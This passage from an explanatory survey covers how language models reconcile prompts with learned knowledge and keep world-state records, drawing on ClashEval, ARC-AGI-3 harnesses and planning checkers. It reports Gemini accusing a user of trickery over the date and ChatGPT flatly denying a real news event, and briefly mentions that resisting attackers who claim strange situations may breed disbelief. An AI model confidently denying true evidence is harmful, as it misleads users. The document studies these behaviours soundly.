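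These experiments are deliberately strange, and few users describe a place by listing random words. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues used ordinary conversations in *PRAGWORLD*. In one, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the other says he didn't. Changing the reply to "he did" changes what is in the garage, so a model with an accurate picture of the scene should change its answers to match. Other edits swapped two objects, altered a number or replaced "all" with "some".

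The researchers made 500 conversations by hand in this way and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.5% of the questions about the original conversations correctly and 72.1% of those about the altered ones. But it got an original and all its altered versions right in only 49.0% of cases, and no other model tested did better. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to answer several questions correctly. The smaller models were also strongly biased toward one answer. Llama-3.2-3B was right on 98.7% of the questions whose correct answer was "no" but only 17.0% of those whose correct answer was "yes", so it can hardly have been basing its answers on the conversation.

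All ten models were small or old, and the best current ones would probably do much better. The scoring method still applies to newer models. A model may answer one question about a described scene correctly only because it tends to answer "no", but it is much less likely to get a set of answers right by accident when the correct answers change with the scene.

### Documents that contradict what the model learned

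Of these worlds, only the days of the week conflicted with what the models had already learned, but prompts often do. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured what happens when a retrieved document disagrees with a model's memory. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They asked each model the questions first without the document and then with it, sometimes with the correct answer and sometimes with an altered one.

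The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. They multiplied doses, records and numbers in the news by factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved dates by up to a century. Names and places had slight, larger and comical changes, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

The table gives results for the six models, all now old. The first two columns cover questions where the model had answered correctly by itself and the document was wrong. The last column covers questions where the model had answered incorrectly by itself and the document was right. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns don't add up to 100 because models sometimes gave a third answer.

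| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its own right answer | Followed the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus both accepted about nine in ten corrections supplied in the prompt. When the prompt contained a false document, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in most cases, and Claude Opus did so half as often. A model can therefore resist false documents without ignoring true ones.

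Wu and colleagues put far more errors into the documents than a search engine would normally return, so these rates do not describe everyday use. They do show that the models adopted a document's figure less often the further it was from their own answer.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The correct answer in the test was 30 mg, but GPT-4o by itself answered 20. With a document that gave 30 mg, it answered 30. With one that gave 45 mg, a moderately dangerous dose, it answered 45. When the document gave 300 mg, it rejected that absurd dose and returned to its own answer of 20.

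Wu and colleagues could see the token probabilities of some models. These models were also less likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a high probability. The effect varied by subject, and at its strongest, each rise of ten percentage points in the probability of the model's own answer lowered its chance of following the document by 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple method for choosing between the model's answers with and without the document. It compares the model's confidence in each answer, relative to its usual confidence in that situation, and picks the higher one. On questions where either GPT-4o's memory or the document was right, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the method also rejected correct documents more often.

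GPT-4 also followed documents less often when the prompt told it to use reasonable judgment based on what it knew than when the prompt told it to adhere strictly to the document. Its own confidence then had more effect on whether it followed the document. Such instructions set what Liu and colleagues, in their definition of hallucination, call the conflict policy. Without such an instruction, the model applies its own policy, which the user cannot see and which differs from model to model.

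### One direction between prompt and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for that policy inside the network. They gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, followed by a question about it. They also instructed the model either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. A model scored a point only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the statement and "London" when told to rely on it.

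After training on such questions, the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B scored between 85% and 95%. The researchers then ran the Llama model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied parts of its internal computation from one run to the other. Copying the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between "Paris" and "London".

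However, when they switched the model to the answer from the prompt, that answer had a low probability until after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source in layers 12 to 16 and retrieve the answer from it in later layers.

To isolate the decision, they searched layer 16 for a single direction, a unit vector u, that carried it. Any hidden state h can be split into the part that lies along u and the rest. They kept the rest and replaced the part along u with a fixed amount c:

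h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

Setting c to 6 should make the model answer from the prompt, and setting it to −6 should make it answer from memory. Minder and colleagues removed the written instruction and used only this setting. The trained Llama model scored 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

The same direction worked in the original chat model, which had no training on the task. With it, the model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. In the base model, the version before chat training, the direction worked only when the prompt included ten examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Mistral and Gemma. Model versions whose hidden states separated the two instructions more clearly along the direction also did better on the task. Apparently, these models already had the direction, and training on the task taught them to set it.

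The model therefore kept what it had learned about France alongside the false statement, and a small change in one layer determined which answer it gave. Similarly, with the shuffled week, the same hidden states contained both the ordinary order and the new one. This also explains why a later instruction can so easily undo a picture supplied in the prompt, since the model still has the learned one.

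Choosing between two ready answers is a modest ability. A coherent picture of Paris being in England would also change its currency, its police and the side of the road people drive on. Minder and colleagues came closest to testing whether models carry through such changes, using arithmetic. In one example, the prompt says that 5 equals 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, so the model has to replace 5 with 9 and calculate the answer, 5. Models were generally better at following the prompt when it stated the final result than when it changed only one part of the calculation. The direction controls which source a model uses, but there is much less evidence that it controls what the model works out from that source.

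### News after the training data ends

The most common conflict between prompt and memory is about time. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. When it gets recent events wrong, the information may be missing from its context, or the model may be rejecting information that is there.

When a model lacks information, putting it in the prompt usually works. Wu and colleagues used articles from March 2024 for the news questions in ClashEval. Without the articles, none of the six models answered more than 11% of these questions correctly. With the correct article, all of them answered at least 90% correctly. Most of the questions asked for details like the number of points a basketball player scored in a final. The models had no strong expectation about such details, so they usually gave the article's answer.

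But a model may not accept surprising news given in its prompt. In November 2025, Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it kept answering that the year was 2024, when its training data ended. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, its replies accused him of trying to trick it, even after he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, Gemini confirmed the headlines he had given it, accepted the date and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

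Karpathy had already put much of the information in the context before Gemini searched, and Gemini had rejected it. Search added detail, but it also changed where the information came from. Gemini gave the same headline much more weight when its own tool returned it than when a user vouched for it. On the Bayesian account of prompts, screenshots are weak evidence if the reader thinks users often fake them.

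This was one conversation, known from Karpathy's own account, and it can't show how often such refusals happen. Several chatbots faced a similar test in early January 2026, when United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reported that, within hours, the magazine *Wired* asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the search service Perplexity the same question about the capture. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Another wrong answer called Maduro the president "as of late 2025", which suggests that the chatbot relied on old information. Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

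This looks like missing information. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that such tools can in theory answer questions about the news promptly, but may not be optimised for it. But a model whose information ends in 2025 should say that it doesn't know whether something happened in January 2026. ChatGPT instead treated the absence of a report as proof that nothing had happened.

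On 5 January, the Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) reported a test with a different result. When asked whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro, ChatGPT found news articles and social media posts reporting the capture, but it presented them as speculative and rejected the premise of the question. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the news and cited several sources. ChatGPT had found the information and discounted it, so another search would not necessarily have helped.

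ClashEval suggests why this happens. The further a document departs from what a model would predict, the less likely the model is to accept it. This helps it reject false documents that contain a tenfold overdose or a comical name, but would also make it doubt true reports of extraordinary events. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, which discusses Gemini's tendency to treat the present as imaginary, offered another possible cause. Attackers often try to control a model by convincing it that its situation is strange, and training it to resist them might also teach it to disbelieve strange things that are true. This is only a guess, but both explanations imply that simply making a model more sceptical or more trusting would make one kind of error more common.

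A model's mistake about the date should be easier to correct than a mistake about a particular event. Every model in public use runs after its training cutoff, so a model that can identify its cutoff as 2024 can infer that the current year is probably later, even with no other evidence. A scaffold can also put the date in the prompt or provide a tool that looks it up. Users on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in the consumer app, where it had tools, but the wrong year in AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

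One user showed the model an image from a security camera, and the model replied that the year on it was wrong. The user played along and claimed to be from the future. Given enough evidence, the model eventually accepted the claim and concluded that it was living in April 2024 and receiving messages from 2025. The evidence had produced a more or less coherent picture of the world that fitted everything in the conversation but was still a year out of date.

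## Experiments where the model writes its own record of the world

In ClashEval and the grid experiments, researchers wrote the description of the situation. An agent that works for many steps needs a description that changes with the situation, and the simplest way to get one is to have the model write it. The scaffold then fixes the form of the record, such as a list of objects and their locations, and the model fills it in and revises it, with no guarantee that what it writes is true. Writing out steps also lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in one pass, so a record could help even when it adds no new information.

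### Notes between the sentences

In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) tested whether GPT-3 did better when it first described the situation in writing. One task used TextWorld, a text adventure in which the player searches a house for an object. The prompt contained worked examples in which a few plain sentences before each step described the situation, for example that the key is in the chest. GPT-3 then wrote its own description before each new action, and the share of its actions that made sense in the game rose from 67.4% to 73.9%. In a second task, it judged whether five-sentence stories were physically plausible, and its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 70.7%.

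Li and colleagues could afford to run each of these experiments only once. They also retrained a smaller model, BART, to predict the descriptions. Over eight runs, the gains averaged about four percentage points in the game and seven on the stories.

The descriptions improved GPT-3's accuracy on the stories even when the prompts were about the same length. With about 3,050 tokens of examples in each prompt, GPT-3 judged 70.7% of the stories correctly when the prompt held 80 sentences with descriptions, and 60.5% when it held 229 sentences without them.

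The choice of facts seemed to matter too. BART scored 79.4% without descriptions and 78.0% when trained on descriptions of the entire house, including rooms the player had not yet seen. Descriptions limited to what the player knew and could use in the next action raised the score to 81.5%. These differences are small, and each figure is uncertain by about two points.

### A record that breaks down

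A record of a five-sentence story has little time to go wrong. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) followed records for up to 40 steps in worlds whose true state a program tracked throughout. Their agent calls a language model three times at each step. The planner reads the record and chooses an action, stating what the action requires and what it should change. After the action, the updater reads the result and revises the record, adding new facts and deleting outdated ones. The checker judges whether the action was valid, but it can't block the action or alter the record.

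The experiments use three worlds. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers to meet a series of goals. In GraphNav, it finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools, some of which need the output of others.

Song and Cai varied the number of items the agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions linking each action to the state of the world (1, 2, 4 or 6). In the main experiment, they ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

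In StatefulPuzzle, the agent succeeded in every run with five items and in none with 20 or more. With ten items, its success depended on the number of conditions. A finer scan with a single condition showed that success dropped near 14 items. In GraphNav, success fell as the number of items or conditions rose, and in ToolDAG extra conditions caused failures even with five items.

They also compared the record with the true state after every step. They counted a record as failed once its accuracy, averaged over a window of steps, fell below half. They also looked for the first invalid action, such as trying a locked door without the key. The second column of the table covers failed runs near the drop in which both events occurred, and gives the share where the record failed before the first invalid action. The other columns give the record's average accuracy in the steps leading up to that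 action. All figures are percentages.

| World and model | Record failed first | Three steps before | Two steps before | One step before | At the invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 84 | 68 | 51 | 39 |
| StatefulPuzzle, GPT-4o mini | 75 | 88 | 73 | 57 | 44 |
| GraphNav, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 | 81 | 66 | 52 | 41 |
| GraphNav, GPT-4o mini | 71 | 86 | 72 | 58 | 46 |
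| ToolDAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 79 | 63 | 49 | 37 |
| ToolDAG, GPT-4o mini | 73 | 84 | 69 | 54 | 42 |

The median lead was two steps in every row. In most of the remaining runs, the two events happened in the same step, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%.

Song and Cai conclude that the agent was acting on a corrupted picture of the world rather than choosing badly from a sound one. This is plausible, but their method was biased towards it because they counted only runs in which both events occurred. That excluded any run in which the agent made an invalid move but its record never failed. They also didn't repair a failing record to see whether the agent recovered, the equivalent of editing the board in Othello-GPT's hidden states.

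The averages fall steadily, but this could be the result of individual records failing suddenly at different moments. Two steps before the invalid action, the record had already failed in at least half of the runs. The average at that point was still 68%, so many of the other records were probably almost entirely correct.

Song and Cai's estimates don't support the claim in their abstract that stronger models reach the boundary later. The drop came at about 9.8 items for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. The limit in this agent evidently doesn't depend on general ability alone.

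All four models are small or old, and a large current model might handle many more items. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests partly because success in pilot runs had already dropped by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of difficulty, so it is a poor guide to how common such drops are. The paper is a preprint, the worlds are artificial, and all the results come from one three-part agent design.

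### Small errors over many steps

Song and Cai regard the sharp drop as evidence against a simpler explanation, on which small errors gradually accumulate. As with the cycles of Schuurmans's system, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake has a chance of pᵗ of completing t steps. At 99% accuracy per step, that is about 37% for 100 steps. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is

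H = ln s / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of H = 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases H about tenfold, to 693.

The same arithmetic can produce a sharp drop in the success rate. Over 40 steps, an agent succeeds 96% of the time if its accuracy per step is 99.9%, 67% of the time at 99%, 13% at 95% and 1.5% at 90%. If each extra item made the record slightly harder to maintain, the agent could go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing after a modest number were added. The success rates therefore can't show whether the agent's ability to maintain the record fell sharply or only slightly.

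The formula assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the rate rises as a task goes on. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total and reported the result. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the latest total was the only record the model had to keep.

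Apart from the two smallest, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost always right on the first turn. The best one, with 32 billion weights, still had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, it would have had about an even chance of completing 69.

Models tend to become less accurate as their context grows, which could explain the decline. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an error in that total did not count against it.

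The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It fits the Bayesian account, in which a prompt is evidence about the source of the text. A page full of wrong sums probably comes from somebody who is bad at sums, so a good prediction of its next line is another wrong sum.

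Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, however, were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not make their accuracy similarly stable. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models try to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation of the text. Another possible explanation is that the setup removed the models' reasoning after each turn, so they may have approached every turn afresh.

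Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. None of the ordinary models Sinha and colleagues tested could reliably add more than about six numbers when they had to answer immediately. With reasoning, GPT-5 could correctly add 2,176 numbers at least 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

Two remedies were tested on models without reasoning training. Telling the Gemma models to check the previous total at each turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but this task suits that remedy unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In a task without such a total, the deleted turns might contain something the model needs.

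Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for agents with tools, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld. In one ALFWorld run, the agent's early notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had found there, and so did its later notes. These percentages depend on personal judgement, since it is often unclear whether a step was a mistake.

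Song and Cai didn't test for self-conditioning, but it may have contributed to the collapses in their experiment, because their planner and updater kept reading a record that the same model had written. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 have no reasoning training, so one would expect them to be vulnerable to it.

### The errors that remain

Keeping a record takes several skills, and newer models have mastered some of them much better than others. The HalluWorld benchmark separates five. Perception questions are about something in the current view, and memory questions require tracking something across earlier views. Consequence questions are about what an action or event would cause. For uncertainty questions, the model has to recognise when the evidence is insufficient. Compound questions require several pieces of evidence at once. Liu and colleagues put them to models in small grid worlds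 with fires, floods and pressure plates, and in records of real terminal sessions. These are the percentages of wrong answers for two models with thinking on:

| Kind of question | Grid, GPT-5.5 | Grid, Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal, GPT-5.5 | Terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequences | 25.3 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
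| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 3.4 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| Compound | 2.7 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 |

GPT-5.5 reported what it was directly shown almost perfectly in both settings. The hardest questions were about consequences in the grid worlds and about uncertainty in the terminal sessions, even though GPT-5.5 had handled uncertainty almost perfectly in the grid worlds. The terminal figures are less certain because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, whereas a program computed the right answers for the grid worlds. People might disagree with GPT-5.4's judgments about whether 50,000 characters of output are enough to answer a question.

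Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's perception errors in the grid from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased its errors about consequences from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that when a model has to imagine a sequence of future events, longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent one that wouldn't happen. But in the terminal sessions, more thinking improved Sonnet's answers to every kind of question.

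Predicting consequences may not be a single skill. In one level, models had to work out which squares a flood would leave passable at a later moment. Both Claude models got every question right, while o3 got 43.3% wrong, even though its overall accuracy was about the same as theirs.

The form of the description also affected accuracy, and in most agents the scaffold determines that form. Liu and colleagues presented the grid worlds either as a list of objects or as a drawing made of text characters. GPT-4o mini got 18.8% of questions wrong with lists and 39.5% with drawings. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 1.1% and 3.1%. Drawings hurt accuracy most on questions that required the model to rotate the scene, and every model got nearly all of those wrong.

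In another comparison, models answered questions either while steering through a grid world or after reading an account of the same route. Steering often reduced reasoning models' errors, especially on questions about consequences and uncertainty. This gives some support to Pezzulo and colleagues' view that feedback from action matters. But steering could increase errors on questions about memory and in long tasks, perhaps because the model had to navigate at the same time.

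Even strong models made the mistake of partly going along with a signpost that contradicted what they could currently observe. The models hadn't written these signs, and they might treat their own notes differently. If they don't, an outdated note could stay in the record for a long time, even alongside an observation that shows it is wrong.

### What GPT-6 Astra kept between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it needs to build a picture of each game and remember it. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

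Both harnesses let Astra carry a record forward. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed for managing its context. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, it also replaces earlier material with a shorter summary, a process called compaction.

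The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. The full results allow a comparison at each setting, again in percentages:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although no reasoning beat a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. In the top row, where reasoning was set to "none", the score was still 61.5 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. If "none" really means that the model does no private reasoning, there was none to preserve, so compaction or some other difference in how the conversation is stored would have to account for most of that gap. ARC Prize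 reports no test of the features one at a time.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the problem more fully, for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a list of past moves with brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model had to work out the game again at each move, and on long games it could no longer see what it had already tried. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the harness caused the low scores, and it too gives results only for both changes together.

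These results need not conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, whose models did better when they lost most of their history. Those models were keeping a running total, which can replace everything that came before it. A game with hidden rules has no such total, and something the player learned on its third move may only matter a hundred moves later. Astra and Sol are also reasoning models, the type that Sinha and colleagues found to be unaffected by earlier mistakes.

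The harness doesn't explain all of Astra's success. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that some reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's didn't. A fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both. On that harness, both models had to rely on notes they had written, and Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

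Astra's notes may be part of the reason. ARC Prize found them more precise and compact than those of other models. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing and the direction it faces. Other notes recorded rules, unfinished plans and the positions of the controls. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had both scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* labels one of their common failures "True Local Effect, False World Model", meaning roughly that the model was right about what an action did but wrong about how the game worked.

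A harness can also raise scores because its designers built their own knowledge into it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. The features that ARC Prize describes in Astra's adapter are not specific to any game. They let the model keep more of what it had worked out, but Astra still had to work out the rules itself.

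Astra's results are therefore good evidence that a strong model can build and use its own record of an unfamiliar world, provided that the scaffold preserves enough of that record. But the worlds are small and always follow the same rules, and the model sees the result of every move, so it can soon discover a mistake in its notes. In contrast, a note about why a customer cancelled an order might stay wrong for months. An agent can also write its record as a program, which it can run and test against what it has observed. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares such programs with a textual record in the same games.

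## Experiments where a program keeps the record or checks the moves

When a model writes its own record of the world, nothing outside the model corrects a false entry. A program can take over part of this work, since it applies its rules the same way every time. Systems vary widely in how much they leave to the model. In some, the program only works out the current state, and the model has to interpret it. In others, the model writes down the rules of a game and takes no part in playing it.

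### Stories turned into states

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. A classic test for children is the Sally–Anne task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The best language models now usually pass short tests like this, but many still do badly on longer stories with more people and objects. They might misread an event, lose track of where things are, or have all the facts right and still draw the wrong conclusion about what someone believes.

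*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called PDDL-Mind to separate these causes. The system is based on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for describing actions to planning programs. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, a character can open a microwave only if they are in the same room as it. Afterwards, the microwave is open and the character has seen everything inside it.

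Yi and colleagues wrote these rules themselves, for a handful of actions such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. The system calls the language model three times per question. The first call translates the opening scene into PDDL, and the second translates the events into a list of actions. An ordinary program then applies the actions in order, skipping any whose preconditions are not met, and records what each character has seen and heard after each action. In the third call, the model reads this record and answers the question.

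They tested GPT-4o on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA is about one person searching a home, MuMa-ToM is about several people who act and talk, and FanToM consists of conversations that people join and leave. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| What GPT-4o received | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story alone, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| Its own list of actions, without computed states | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
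| The actions and the computed states | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| People, for comparison | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

The FanToM column mixes two slightly different averages. On the average used in its first row, the full system scored 78.5%.

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test reading and state tracking. The computed states clearly helped, but on all three benchmarks, most of the improvement came earlier, when GPT-4o turned the story into a list of actions without any outside check. Even when GPT-4o also had to invent the rules, it scored 74.9%, 78.9% and 69.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing the story in a tidier form, as with the stated coordinates in the grid experiments.

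The gains on MMToM-QA were also uneven. GPT-4o improved from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs, but from 43.5% to 85.7% on questions about goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve on beliefs, while its score on goals rose from 51.5% to 89.0%. The program lists everything a person saw and left behind, which helps in working out what that person is looking for.

The researchers examined 40 of the answers that GPT-4o still got wrong. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete, and in the other 27 the record was right but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one story, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then the microwave. GPT-4o translated her walk to the fridge as a move to another room, but the program skipped this impossible action and correctly recorded that she saw a bag of chips in the microwave. GPT-4o was asked whether she was more likely to be looking for chips or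 a remote control. She had left the chips where they were, so the remote control was the better answer. GPT-4o's reasoning raised the possibility that she was looking for something else, but it still chose the chips.

A similar mistranslation caused more trouble in a story about David, who opens a kitchen cabinet. GPT-4o labelled the cabinet as a location, so the program accepted David's walk to it as a change of place and then rejected his attempt to open it. The record ended there and listed no cabinets among the things he had seen, and GPT-4o had to answer from that record. A program can apply its rules correctly and still produce a false record if the model describes the scene wrongly.

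PDDL-Mind also depends on how well its rules suit the stories, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect this fit. For instance, someone's behaviour may depend on the customs of their profession, which a list of who opened what would not capture.

### A checker for stacking blocks

A program can also check what a model proposes to do. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a complete plan and a set of checkers tests it. If the plan fails any check, the software puts the problems found in a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out. Any plan that passes obeys the checkers' rules, but the model may never propose one.

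Blocksworld is a standard test of planning. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on top of each other, and the planner has to rearrange them, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems, or 34%, after seeing one worked example. Of 50 people who tried one problem each, 39 solved theirs.

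One problem starts with a single stack, which from top to bottom is yellow, red, orange and blue. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue. This plan works:

1. Take yellow off red and put it on the table.
2. Take red off orange and put it on the table.
3. Take orange off blue and put it on the table.
4. Pick up yellow and stack it on blue.
5. Pick up red and stack it on yellow.

GPT-4's first plan began by taking the red block off the orange one, although the yellow block was on top of the red one. VAL, a standard program for checking plans, rejected this step because the red block was not clear. GPT-4's fourth plan correctly put the top three blocks on the table, but then stacked red on yellow before trying to move yellow. VAL reported that yellow was not clear. GPT-4 only had to move yellow before red, but its next two plans again put a block on yellow and then tried to pick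 yellow up. Every step in the seventh plan was legal, but the finished stack was wrong.

VAL rejected seven plans in a row, each time with an accurate reason. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) lists three kinds of feedback that VAL can provide: an unmet precondition, an unmet goal, and an action applied to something it can't apply to. None of these includes what the model should do instead. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow for checkers that suggest changes, but these require a program that can do part of the planning.

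Most problems went better than this one. The researchers gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback on each of 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed at first. It solved 41 of them, after an average of 3.7 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues later cited this as an improvement to 82%, without mentioning that the figure covers only problems GPT-4 had already failed. If those 50 were typical of its failures, its overall success rate with VAL would be about 88%.

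A separate experiment with 100 problems found the same rate. In Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, GPT-4 either made one attempt or made up to 15 with a checker, which was VAL or GPT-4 itself:

| Who checked GPT-4's plans | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody, one attempt | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 55% |
| VAL | 88% |

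GPT-4 was a poor checker because it approved nearly everything, including 38 of the 45 incorrect final plans. Some of its small gain may have come from having more attempts.

When the checker reported only whether a plan was valid, GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems. When the checker also identified the first error, GPT-4 solved 43, and listing all the errors did no better. With 50 problems, a difference of six could be chance. Much of the benefit therefore came from reliably rejecting invalid plans and letting GPT-4 try again. But GPT-4's guesses still had to be fairly good, because random guessing would rarely produce a correct ten-step plan.

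Changing the names in the same problems shows how much depended on those guesses. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack" and taking it off another becomes "feast", but the rules are unchanged. VAL works just as well on this version, but with its feedback GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 problems that it had failed at first. A language model was also useless as a checker here, though in the opposite way. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it recognised only 3 of 100 correct plans.

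Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan by themselves, but none of the models in these experiments was trained to reason at length before answering. Their failure rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The experiments are better evidence of what the checker and the model each contribute. A reliable checker guarantees that any plan it accepts obeys its rules, but the model still has to produce a plan that passes.

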